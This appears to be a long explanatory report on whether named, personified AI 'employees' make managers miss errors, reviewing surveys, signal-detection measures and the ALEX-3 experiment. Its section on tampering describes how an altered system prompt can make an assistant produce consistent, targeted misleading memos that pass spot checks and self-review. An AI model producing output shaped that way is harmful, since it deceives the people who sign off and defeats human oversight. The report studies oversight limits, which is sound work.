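# Do named, personified AI assistants at work make employees less likely to notice manipulated output?

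## Personified assistants and what noticing a bad output involves

Some companies now use personified assistants, which are AI systems presented to staff as colleagues, with a name, a character, a job title or a place in a team. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative case in which a mid-sized firm puts an AI agent called Heath Ledger in charge of accounts payable. The agent has a job description, a place on the finance team's workflow chart and a monthly performance review. When an invoice arrives, it extracts the vendor, amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order and drafts a short memo that lists any discrepancies and recommends approving, rejecting or holding the payment. Staff reach the agent through a shared inbox or a chat thread. The agent cannot release money until a human manager signs off.

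That signature is the firm's protection against a bad memo. A memo can be bad because of an ordinary error, which is an unintended mistake such as a wrong figure or an invented source. It can also be bad because of tampering, which is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an assistant's instructions, memory, data or tools that alters its output. The question is whether the assistant's name and job title make the manager less likely to catch a bad memo, especially one that results from tampering. Most of the relevant experiments tested ordinary errors, so they provide only indirect evidence about tampering.

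### The layers of personification

A company can add human qualities to an assistant one at a time: a name, first-person writing, a warm tone, a job title or a manager. In *The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots*, an experiment on hiring a tax adviser, the AI avatar has a name (Anna), a face, a voice and a first-person script, but no manager. Heath Ledger has a title and a manager, but might write in very flat prose.

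None of this requires a different model. Wiles and colleagues point out that an "AI employee" is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates directly. It differs in its formal role, which may include access to data and some authority to act. These affect what the assistant can do as well as how it is presented, since one that can schedule payments can do more damage than one that only drafts. Researchers who want to measure the effect of presentation alone therefore change how they describe the system to people and keep the system or its output the same.

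In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) distinguish humanlike design, which the developer chooses, from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Either can occur without the other. People see a sad or happy face in a car's headlights, and an employee may use an assistant called Alex for months and still think of it as a search box. An experiment that adds a name and finds no effect may therefore show only that the name did not change how participants saw the assistant.

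### Four steps from a bad memo to a report

Suppose someone has tampered with Heath Ledger and the manager receives a misleading memo. To expose the tampering, the manager must check the memo against something, see the fault, suspect more than an ordinary error, and report it to someone who can examine the assistant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight down similarly. Overseers need access to the relevant cues, the ability to detect and interpret them, and the authority, skill and willingness to act. Because each step depends on the one before, small failure rates compound. If each of the manager's four steps succeeded four times in five, the whole chain would succeed about 41% of the time.

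Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept an automated system's output instead of checking it themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it can persist even when contradictory information is available. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A manager who pays an inflated invoice because the assistant's memo recommends approval makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a duplicate invoice that the memo never mentions makes an error of omission.

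Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has worked well so far. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Finance managers often work under these conditions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

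People can check an assistant's output and still miss its faults. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six short tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual case. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faults that caused a check to fail.

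Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. That gap probably overstates the value of looking longer, because the time on resolved tasks includes fixing the defect. Skill also seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The experiment is evidence about how hard the second step is. It did not test personification or tampering, because the researchers did not vary how human the agent seemed, and the defects they planted looked like ordinary coding errors to participants.

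The third step matters far more for tampering than for error. A manager who spots a wrong amount will usually correct it and move on. That may well be enough for an ordinary error, but if someone has altered the assistant's instructions, it fixes only one memo and leaves the cause in place. Giving the assistant a name might make the manager more likely to assume an innocent mistake, since colleagues make them all the time, but this is conjecture.

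The last step is reporting. Gaube and colleagues describe how the person working with the system can alert developers or others who can study its behaviour as a whole and change it. Reporting is also easy to confuse with escalation, which means asking another person to review the work. Escalation is less useful here because a second manager who rereads the memo can see no more of the assistant's instructions than the first could.

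### Why tampering is harder to notice than error

Ordinary errors often conflict with something an employee can check. A misread invoice produces a total that does not match the purchase order, and a search for an invented source turns up nothing. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Someone who tampers with an assistant can try to avoid such conflicts by keeping its output within the range of normal decisions. For example, an altered memo might recommend approving an invoice that a careful clerk would have held.

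Manipulated output can also be consistent. Most assistants work from a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model and users usually cannot see. Changing that prompt can affect the summary, the recommendation and the reply to any follow-up question. If a manager asks the assistant to double-check its own memo, the same altered prompt can shape the second answer, so that answer is very weak evidence that the memo is right.

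Tampering can target a single decision and leave the rest of the assistant's work unchanged. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 memos a month and tampering affects three of them, all about one supplier. A random spot check of 20 memos has about a 6% chance of including any of the three, and the checker would still have to recognise the problem. Targeted tampering also undermines the common remedy of improving trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches a system's actual reliability. A manager who believes the assistant is right 99.7% of the time would be perfectly calibrated on average but still badly wrong about that supplier.

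Some tampering will be less careful than this and look stranger than any ordinary error, and repeated tampering leaves a pattern. Gaube and colleagues observe that some signals appear only in aggregate. An auditor with a year of memos might see that every doubtful invoice from one vendor has been approved, but a manager reading one memo cannot. People who sign off one document at a time are at the greatest disadvantage.

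### Measuring how well a reviewer does

Experiments on review mostly report three scores. Recall is the share of the errors present that a reviewer catches. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that mark real errors. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Two hypothetical managers review the same memos. The first flags 60% of the bad memos and 10% of the good ones, while the second flags 40% and 4%. The first has higher recall, but which manager has the higher F1 depends on how common bad memos are.

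| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad memos flagged (recall) | 60% | 40% |
| Good memos flagged (false alarms) | 10% | 4% |
| Precision if 1 memo in 10 is bad | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| F1 if 1 memo in 10 is bad | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Precision if 1 memo in 100 is bad | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| F1 if 1 memo in 100 is bad | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 1.00 |

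The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. These impressions follow one bell curve for good outputs and another, shifted towards suspicion, for bad ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts flagging outputs. In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" often means recall, which is a different quantity.

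Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas, where H is the share of bad outputs flagged, F is the share of good outputs flagged, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the first reviewer, Z(0.60) is 0.25 and Z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53. For the second, Z(0.40) is −0.25 and Z(0.04) is −1.75, so d′ is 1.50. The two are almost equally good at telling bad memos from good ones, but the second needs more evidence before flagging one. The first reviewer flags a memo once what they see in it is about 2.2 times as likely in a bad memo as in a good one, while the second waits until it is about 4.5 times as likely.

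The best threshold depends on how common bad outputs are and on the relative costs of the two kinds of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the odds that an output is good by the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss, where each cost includes the value of the correct response forgone. If one memo in ten is bad, the first reviewer's threshold suits a firm for which a missed error costs about four times as much as a needless query, and the second reviewer's suits one for which it costs about twice as much. If only one memo in a thousand is bad, the first reviewer's threshold makes sense only when a miss costs about 450 times as much as a false alarm. Tampering is presumably rarer than ordinary error, so a manager who wants strong evidence before suspecting it may be acting sensibly, even though they will miss most of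 it.

The way a system presents its help can change people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked unaided, and others had various kinds of AI help that was right 70% of the time. Designs in which the AI made a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. However, a "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI mistake, and none of the designs varied how human the AI seemed.

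These numbers can also change because a reviewer reads fewer memos. Suppose the first reviewer starts approving half of the memos without opening them. Flags fall to 30% of bad memos and 5% of good ones, so d′ drops to 1.12 and c rises to 1.08. By these measures, the reviewer has become less perceptive and more lenient, although only the number of memos they read has changed. An experiment that records only flags cannot show whether someone missed a problem while reading a memo or never read it. Researchers also need to record time spent, or which documents people opened.

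### Rival predictions

*The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots* gives the usual argument that people will trust a human-like assistant more: people tend to treat computers as they treat other people, an AI that looks or behaves like a human feels more familiar, and familiarity raises initial trust. A manager who trusts Heath Ledger more might read fewer memos, or might read them all but want more evidence before objecting.

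The experiment in that article offers limited support. The analysis covered 781 participants, who watched a one-minute video of either a human accountant or the avatar Anna and then rated the adviser. They found the avatar less human and less intelligent, but in the statistical model, seeing the avatar instead of the accountant had no direct effect on trust. The experiment compared a person with a human-like AI. Testing the prediction properly would require comparing a human-like AI with a plain one and measuring whether people check the advice, because people can say they trust an adviser and still check what it tells them.

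The opposite prediction is that giving the assistant a name and a personality would make the manager flag memos more readily. People credit machines with being objective, and a personified assistant may lose some of that credit because it reminds them of colleagues, who can be biased or inconsistent. The manager would then catch more bad memos but also query more good ones, so recall would rise without any improvement in d′.

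Wiles has suggested that managers check an AI employee's work less because it seems to belong to someone else, a mechanism that requires no change in trust. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared an AI tool to a spreadsheet, whose mistakes feel like the user's own. If the spreadsheet is called Steve, the mistakes at some point become Steve's. This fits the finding by Wiles and colleagues that managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts caught fewer planted errors when the supposed author was an AI employee rather than an AI tool. There was no significant effect across all managers.

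These accounts imply different effects on how often managers notice tampering. If personification only moves the criterion, its effect depends on whether altered memos look different from good ones. If they look the same, d′ is zero, so a manager who flags 10% of good memos will also flag 10% of altered ones, and becoming more suspicious would raise both rates equally. If personification reduces checking, it does the most harm where a check would have exposed the tampering, for instance when the original invoice contradicts the memo but the manager never opens it.

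## How common AI "employees" are and how much workers say they check

Before running their experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance how their companies present AI. Of these, 31% said leadership presents it as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

### What the 23% measures

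Managers answered yes or no to the statement "My company has AI agents listed on our org and/or work charts." A note explained that "AI agents" meant software that takes on tasks or roles, not people who work in AI. The statement covers anything from a named agent with a manager and a monthly review to a box marked "invoice matching" on a department's workflow diagram, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many firms name their agents.

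Among managers who reported AI agents on their org chart, 51% said their organisation presents AI as a teammate, compared with 24% of other managers. Because the other managers are more than three times as numerous, they still make up about three in five of those who said AI is presented as a teammate.

The 23% is also a share of managers, not companies. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* wrongly reports that nearly a quarter of firms list AI agents on their charts. The two shares could differ greatly. If 23 of 100 managers surveyed worked at one company with agents on its chart, and the other 77 each worked at a different company without them, the survey would show 23% of managers but only about 1% of companies.

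Answers also varied with rank. The published breakdown implies that about 30% of managers reported agents on an org chart, compared with about 20% of directors and vice-presidents and 17% of executives. Managers may be more likely to work at very large firms, where the practice is more common. Some may also have been describing a team diagram, since executives ought to know what is on the official chart.

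### Who answered

Wiles and colleagues recruited respondents through a commercial expert network. Respondents had to work in the private sector, have at least two years' experience, manage staff or review others' work, and look at documents such as budgets or job descriptions at least once a quarter. Two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives, and about 85% were in the United States. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, the rest came from Canada and the European Union. The paper dates the survey to January 2025. This must be an error, because the trial registration by Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, dates the work to January 2026, which makes the figures nearly a year old.

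About four in five of these managers used a language model at least weekly. Among US employees in general, 28% use AI that often, according to a study by Gallup and two partner organisations that Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. The 23% therefore can't be applied to the whole workforce. The gap does not prove that the sample is unusual for its type, because senior office staff would use AI more than the average employee in any case.

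Figures on how many organisations use agents at all vary so much that they provide only a weak check on the 23% said to have them on a chart. Wiles and colleagues cite surveys in which between 23% and 35% of organisations had adopted agents. If that is right, the share with agents on a chart is surprisingly high, since it would mean that most adopters had put them there. However, the adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as adoption. The low end of that range comes from McKinsey's 2025 survey, and HCAMag quotes the same survey as showing that 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. Smith (2026), in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, cites KPMG Canada research in which 77% of Canadian organisations already used agents for tasks such as sharing knowledge.

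### How firms with agents on the chart differ

| Share of managers | Agents on a chart | No agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| Technology firm | 22% | 17% |
| Financial services firm | 19% | 16% |
| Own manager encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
| Organisation presents AI as a tool | 76% | 56% |
| Organisation presents AI as a teammate | 51% | 24% |
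| Organisation discourages AI use | 18% | 9% |
| Uses generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |
| "I review AI-generated content more thoroughly" | 66% | 59% |

Firm size matters more than sector. These figures imply that about 35% of managers at firms with more than 10,000 employees reported agents on a chart, compared with about 20% elsewhere. The differences for technology and finance are only a few points. Encouragement from the manager's own boss differs by 18 points. Any difference in how the two groups check AI output could therefore come from the firm's size or its enthusiasm for AI rather than from the chart.

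### Why companies do it, and some examples

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for Boston Consulting Group's research institute, say that leaders expect giving AI human qualities to make it feel less foreign to staff, or to signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers. Wiles, one of those colleagues, came across the practice at a conference in October 2025. Two HR executives there said that treating agents like real employees raised productivity and put their companies at the cutting edge, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*.

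The survey gives some reason to doubt that presenting AI as a teammate or employee reassures people. Managers whose leadership presented AI this way were keener to adopt it and more optimistic, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use AI. Managers whose leadership presented it as a tool were also keen to adopt it, without the extra worry. These are correlations, and a manager who distrusts an employer's plans for AI could easily still sign a particular memo without reading it.

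Most of the known examples come from interviews and press reports:

- A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues about an agent with a job description and performance targets. The paper calls it Orion, which is a pseudonym. The Star has almost the same quotation about an agent called Scout, so the two are probably one.
- Another manager's firm has an agent called Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.
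- The bank BNY Mellon says it has "digital employees" who work on its payments team.
- At a large consulting firm, staff can create "AI coworkers" trained on their own knowledge. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, plan to study what happens when half of the staff receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so.
- The journalist Evan Ratliff is the only human at HurumoAI, a company he set up partly as a joke. Its other two co-founders are AI agents called Kyle Law and Megan Flores, each with an email address.

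Suppliers encourage the idea of AI as an employee. Amazon describes the next phase of AI in its customer service product as "intelligent teammates", and Microsoft has marketed agents as a way to "scale your team".

In some cases, no person checks the AI's work. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that Autonomous Workforce, a product from the software company ServiceNow, resolves more than 90% of the company's own basic IT problems without human intervention. Personifying an AI can affect whether people notice tampering only where someone still reviews the output, as in the accounts payable example.

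### What workers say about checking

Published figures on how many employees check AI output range from nearly all to hardly any. Much of the disagreement arises because employees were asked different questions.

In the 2025 global study that the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. The 66% could include people who nearly always check. Someone who uses AI output 200 times a year and checks it 99% of the time has about an 87% chance of using at least one piece unchecked.

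Other surveys asked people whether they check AI output. In the *AI Oversight Gap Report*, published in April 2026 by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, 35% of more than 1,000 employed US adults said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The calculator website Omni Calculator surveyed over 400 engineering professionals and students, and nearly nine in ten said they verify outputs before relying on them, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). Engineers may well check more than other people because a wrong load calculation can be dangerous, but Omni Calculator also has some interest in reporting that people double-check AI calculations.

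An employee who checks 99% of the time would count as a non-checker in the Melbourne study and as a checker in the other two. The three results are therefore less contradictory than they look and cannot be averaged into a single rate.

The most alarming claim comes from the headline of Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (October 2026), that "barely any workers" verify the information AI gives them. This could mean that few workers check everything or that few check anything, which would be very different findings, and the headline is weak evidence for either.

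Several surveys measure workers' opinions about checking AI rather than how often they check it. Connext Global (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work. Only 17% said AI can run with minimal human involvement, while 70% thought reliable AI needs either light review or dedicated oversight (Human Resources Director, *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*). In a second Resume Now survey, described in *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), 97% of workers said they turn to their own judgment or to colleagues before AI. This conflicts with the company's earlier 35% figure only if people act on their opinions, and evidently many do not. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a study, possibly the Melbourne one, in which most employees admitted that they did not fact-check AI results before using them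 at work, although almost half of those who used AI did not trust it.

If people who distrust AI often fail to check its output anyway, trusting a human-like assistant more may do little to change how much they check it. Time pressure, or a belief that checking is someone else's job, could matter more.

Workers also have reasons to overstate how much they check. Over half of the employees in the Melbourne study said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. People who mislead their boss about using AI may also mislead a pollster about whether they read its output. The true rate of unchecked output is probably higher than people admit, though nobody has measured by how much.

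Even honest respondents may mean different things by "check". Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something but can't tell when they have finished verifying it, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it is or what it looks like. One manager may therefore "review" a memo by reading it for tone, and another by opening the original invoice. Some may not read it at all. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some business leaders have one AI check another's work.

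All of these surveys concern ordinary AI output and its errors. They don't measure how often employees would catch tampering, which someone who reads a memo only for tone would probably miss.

### The managers who say they review more thoroughly

In the last row of the table, 66% of managers at companies that put AI on the org chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other companies. At first sight, this is good news for the companies that do so, since one might expect the reverse if personification made people careless.

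The gap is small, and with roughly 290 managers in one group and 970 in the other, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem, because the published statement does not say what the review is more thorough than. Managers might be comparing how they review AI content with how they review a colleague's work, how they reviewed AI content last year, or how other managers review it. Someone who used to skim AI drafts and now reads half of each one could truthfully agree.

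Managers at firms with agents on the org chart also agreed more often with nearly every statement about AI, including conflicting ones. They were more likely to say that their organisation presents AI as a tool, that it presents AI as a teammate and that it discourages AI use. This may reflect the mixed messages that large companies send. But some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and having a few more of them in one group could produce a seven-point gap without any difference in behaviour.

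If the extra effort is real, it might have other causes. A company that formally lists its agents may also have written rules on who must approve their work. Managers at such companies use AI more, so they may have seen more of its mistakes and learned to look for them.

In the experiment that followed, when managers reviewed documents they had been told came from an AI tool, those at firms with agents on the org chart caught 37% of the planted errors, compared with 42% for managers at other firms. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the first group, which had claimed more thorough review, was better at catching errors.

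None of these surveys gives separate checking rates for assistants with and without a name, a job title or a place in a team. The 66% and 59% figures come closest, but they group managers by employer rather than by the assistant they use. A manager whose firm lists an AI assistant on its org chart may never have worked with it, and the AI content that managers say they review thoroughly may come from an ordinary chatbot.

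## The ALEX-3 experiment: the same documents from a tool, an AI employee or a person

Firms that give AI agents job titles differ from other firms in many ways, so a survey cannot show whether the titles themselves make managers check less. Wiles and colleagues avoided this problem by giving managers identical documents and deciding at random what to tell them about the author. They planted errors in the documents to represent ordinary mistakes. The experiment did not involve a manipulated assistant, so it gives no direct evidence about whether managers would notice manipulated output.

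### What the managers did

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same 1,261 managers to a second session. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, on a screen where they could highlight passages, flag errors and leave comments. The researchers rotated the order so that each document appeared equally often in each position. Every manager had also checked a short document at the end of the survey, which gave the researchers a measure of their skill.

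Before starting, each manager read one of three descriptions of where the drafts came from. The finance versions differed as follows:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | Recently adopted | Six months | Six months |
| Reports to the manager | No | Yes | Yes |
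| On the department's org chart | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Background | Generative AI | Generative AI | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

Of the managers invited, 857 took part. The analysis excluded 44 of them for failing an attention check, which told them to choose the number 3 on a scale. That left 813, with 261 in the tool group, 274 in the AI-employee group and 278 in the human-employee group. A hundred of them never submitted a review, so the results on catching errors cover 713 people.

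When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 89% of managers in the AI-employee group answered correctly, as did about three-quarters of each of the other two groups. The managers who answered incorrectly would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

The main score was F1. Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. Other questions covered how confident they were in signing off, how much authority they would give such an assistant, and how they felt about AI.

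Wiles and colleagues measured escalation twice. When asking for another reviewer carried no penalty, about 97% of the tool group did so, which makes that measure almost useless for comparing groups. In the second version, managers who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept what they had. This time, 46% of the tool group asked. The researchers call this costly escalation, but only managers who had done well lost tickets by asking, so the choice partly depends on how well managers think they did.

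### No significant effect across all managers

Across the whole sample, the AI-employee description did not significantly change any of the main outcomes. Average F1 was 0.481 in the tool group and 0.003 lower in the AI-employee group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -0.040 to +0.034, so the experiment is fairly good evidence against a large average effect. Recall was 0.411 in the tool group and also 0.003 lower in the AI-employee group. Costly escalation was 2 percentage points higher in the AI-employee group, a difference well within the range of chance.

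The AI-employee description changed a few attitudes. Managers who had read about ALEX-3 were 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, up from 58%. The description did not make them more eager to adopt AI, more worried about their jobs or more confident in signing off. About 88% of the tool group would rather spend money on improving the AI system than on hiring people, and the description did not change that preference.

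Managers in every group missed most of the errors, catching only about two in five, even though they knew to look for them and had a time limit that forced them to concentrate. For anyone relying on a manager's sign-off, this low catch rate is probably a bigger problem than whether the draft is attributed to a tool, an AI employee or a person.

### Managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart

Wiles and colleagues then looked separately at managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. These managers made up 23% of the original survey, and the AI-employee description seemed to matter for them. The table gives the average for those told about a tool and the estimated change under the other descriptions.

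| Outcome | Tool average, all managers | AI-employee change, all managers | Tool average, chart firms | AI-employee change, chart firms | Human-employee change, chart firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 | +0.053 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 | +0.021 |
| Costly escalation | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
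| Accountability given to self | 59 | −1 | 51 | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 | −20 |

The fall in F1 is about 16% of the tool group's average, and the rise in escalation is about 44%. The human-employee description produced no such fall. If anything, managers at these firms did slightly better when they thought a person had written the drafts, and they asked for fewer extra reviews. (They gave the AI system no accountability because there was no AI in their version of the story.)

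Managers' precision fell along with their recall when the documents were described as coming from an AI employee instead of a tool. Applying the averages to 100 planted errors gives about 37 correct flags and 16 false ones with the tool description, and about 30 correct and 18 false with the AI-employee description. If managers had only wanted more evidence before flagging anything, they would have raised fewer false alarms as well. The pattern looks more like careless reading than caution, or in signal-detection terms, lower sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion. This interpretation is tentative because the drop in precision is less certain than the drop in recall.

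The published tables do not show how long managers spent on each document or how many they opened. F1, the main measure, also excludes anyone who flagged nothing, so it misses the most dangerous kind of reviewer, a manager who approves everything without reading it.

### The accountability explanation

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label changes whose work the document seems to be. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is the author and expects to answer for it. Psychologists have found that people who expect others to judge their decisions look harder at the evidence, so this manager should check the budget carefully. If an employee drafted the budget, the manager is only supervising, and any mistake seems to be the employee's.

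If this argument were the whole explanation, managers would also have checked a human employee's work less, but they did not. According to The Star, Wiles thinks managers see mistakes by a human subordinate or a tool as their own responsibility. An AI employee, however, seems separate enough from the manager to take the blame, but the firm can't discipline it as it could a person. One manager interviewed for the study said of a mistake by an AI that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

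The researchers call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. They borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and does the work. Heath Ledger's manager keeps the right to approve invoices, but if the manager stops looking at them, real authority moves to the software.

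To explain why this happens only at firms with agents on the org chart, Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers elsewhere don't take the phrase "AI employee" seriously. A manager who has never seen software on an org chart reads about ALEX-3 and still thinks of it as software. Where the firm has put agents into its formal structure, people find the role believable and act on it.

The explanation fits some details better than simple trust in the AI does. Managers were no more confident in signing off when they read that ALEX-3 had written the documents, and at chart firms they wanted more help. Wiles told HCAMag that their attitude was "it's already not my job". She also suggested that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee, which is a form of trust in the employer rather than the AI.

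Other details fit less well. The accountability shifts at chart firms differ from those at other firms only at the 10% significance level, weaker than the usual 5%. Managers also assigned the points after the review, so some might have blamed the AI because they knew they had checked carelessly.

At firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI-employee description moved about 6 points of accountability from the manager to the AI system, but F1 and escalation barely changed. If shifting responsibility were enough to make people check less, these managers should have caught fewer errors too.

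Managers did not shift the blame to leadership either. According to the Star, Wiles speculated that managers could dismiss a mistake as the fault of the technology team or of the executives who wanted AI employees. At chart firms, leadership's share of the blame fell by about 3 points under the AI-employee description, although that change could be chance. The points went mainly to the AI system, with a few to the manager's own team.

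Some evidence points the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns firms that merely pairing an employee with AI can make that person seem mainly responsible. Both effects could happen at once. A manager may feel that a bad payment was Heath Ledger's mistake while everyone else in the company thinks it was the manager's. Even at chart firms, managers who read about ALEX-3 assigned more accountability to themselves than to the AI.

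Workplace approval procedures could also explain the result, without any shifting of blame. Firms that list agents on an org chart may also require two people to approve an agent's work. A manager used to that system might read the first draft less closely and then ask for the second review, as they would at work. The experiment did not record firms' approval rules, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from blame-shifting.

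### How firm is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small. If managers from chart firms made up the same 23% of the people who submitted reviews, the evidence on catching errors comes from about 164 managers, or roughly 55 per description. According to Bedard's registration, the team planned for about 260 people per description, a size suited to finding average effects.

The key statistic is the interaction, the difference between the label's effect at chart firms and its effect at other firms. For F1 it is −0.084 (standard error 0.039, 95% confidence interval about −0.16 to −0.01). If there were no true difference, an estimate at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With this standard error, an estimate must be beyond 0.076 in either direction to be significant. If the true difference were 0.04, any significant estimate would therefore be at least 1.9 times too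 large.

Checking several subgroups also raises the chance of finding one that differs by luck. The team tested whether daily use of AI, working in technology or working at a large firm produced the same pattern, and reported that none did. This is evidence that the chart is not just a stand-in for one of those things. But if no real difference existed, dividing the managers in four ways would still give about a 12% chance of at least one result as strong as the F1 interaction. The corresponding figure for costly escalation is under 2%. The evidence for extra requests for review is therefore stronger than the evidence for missed errors, although press coverage has concentrated on the errors.

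This subgroup result would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the subgroup before seeing the data. The public registry entry lists the three descriptions, the outcomes and the characteristics used to balance the groups (professional field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI). It does not mention org charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The consultant Ragnar Heil, who wrote in November 2026 about a later version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, says the split was not the primary one they had registered. But the team had asked about org charts before the experiment and put one in the ALEX-3 description, so they already had org charts in mind when they designed it.

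Dropouts weaken the comparison a little. Of the people assigned to the tool description, 65% returned for the second session, compared with 69% in each of the other groups. In the final sample, 47% of the AI-employee group worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 56% in each of the other groups. Firm size made almost no difference to the label's effect on F1, so this imbalance probably had little effect on the overall results. No published table shows whether the three groups were similar within the chart firms, where a few unusual people could affect the results much more.

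The statistical model probably overstates the gap. To get a steadier estimate, it assumes that working at a chart firm changes scores equally in the tool and human-employee groups. The results suggest otherwise, because at chart firms the human-employee group did better than the tool group. Working backwards from the published averages suggests that the AI-employee group at chart firms actually scored about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for the tool group, a fall of about 5 points, or 11%.

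The same arithmetic reduces the fall in the manager's own accountability from about 9 points to 5, and the rise in escalation from 22 points to 19. These figures are rough because they leave out the model's adjustments for each manager's earlier score and background. The effects are in the same direction as the published results, but a firm deciding how seriously to take the problem should also consider the smaller numbers.

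As a further check, Wiles and colleagues report that the AI-employee label has a distinct effect when the human-employee group is the baseline. This does not count as a second confirmation, because it is the same model with a different baseline, and the interaction (−0.084) and its standard error (0.039) are exactly the same as before. The human-employee group is still informative. By the same rough reconstruction, managers reviewing Alex's work had an F1 of about 0.48 at chart firms, 8 or 9 points higher than those reviewing ALEX-3's.

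### What the label changed

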